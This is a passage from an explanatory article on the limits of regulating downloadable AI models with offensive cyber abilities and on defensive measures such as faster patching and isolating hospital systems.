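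Governments can enforce the law against developers, hosts and attackers, but they can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. A person who breaks into the photo website commits a crime whichever model they use. In June the US government could take Fable offline in a day because Anthropic controlled every copy. A similar order against a downloadable model would stop new downloads from sites that comply, but existing copies would keep running.

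National rules are also limited because the leading open models come from China. Ergo was about three months further behind the closed frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States banned open releases at Ergo's level, attackers could use the stronger Chinese model, while American defenders who won't run Chinese software would lose their best open option. Only an agreement that included China would slow the spread of these abilities much, and it would have to come before the release of any model it was meant to stop.

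### Hardening the targets

Better defences help no matter which model the attacker uses. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and called on organisations to act. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict strong offensive abilities to friendly users. The newsletter's reading is consistent with AISI's advice that organisations should use the short time they have to fix basic weaknesses and adopt AI-assisted defences.

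Ament and colleagues make more specific proposals. They say software makers should keep a security fix private until it is ready to ship, move fixes more quickly from test versions to the version everyone uses, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days.

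These steps are hardest for open-source projects like the photo library, whose volunteers work in public and can't easily hide a fix. Hospitals, by contrast, may have to wait a year before they can install an existing fix. They can still separate old machines from the internet, remove services nobody uses and watch for intruders. These measures don't depend on knowing which model is attacking or who published it.
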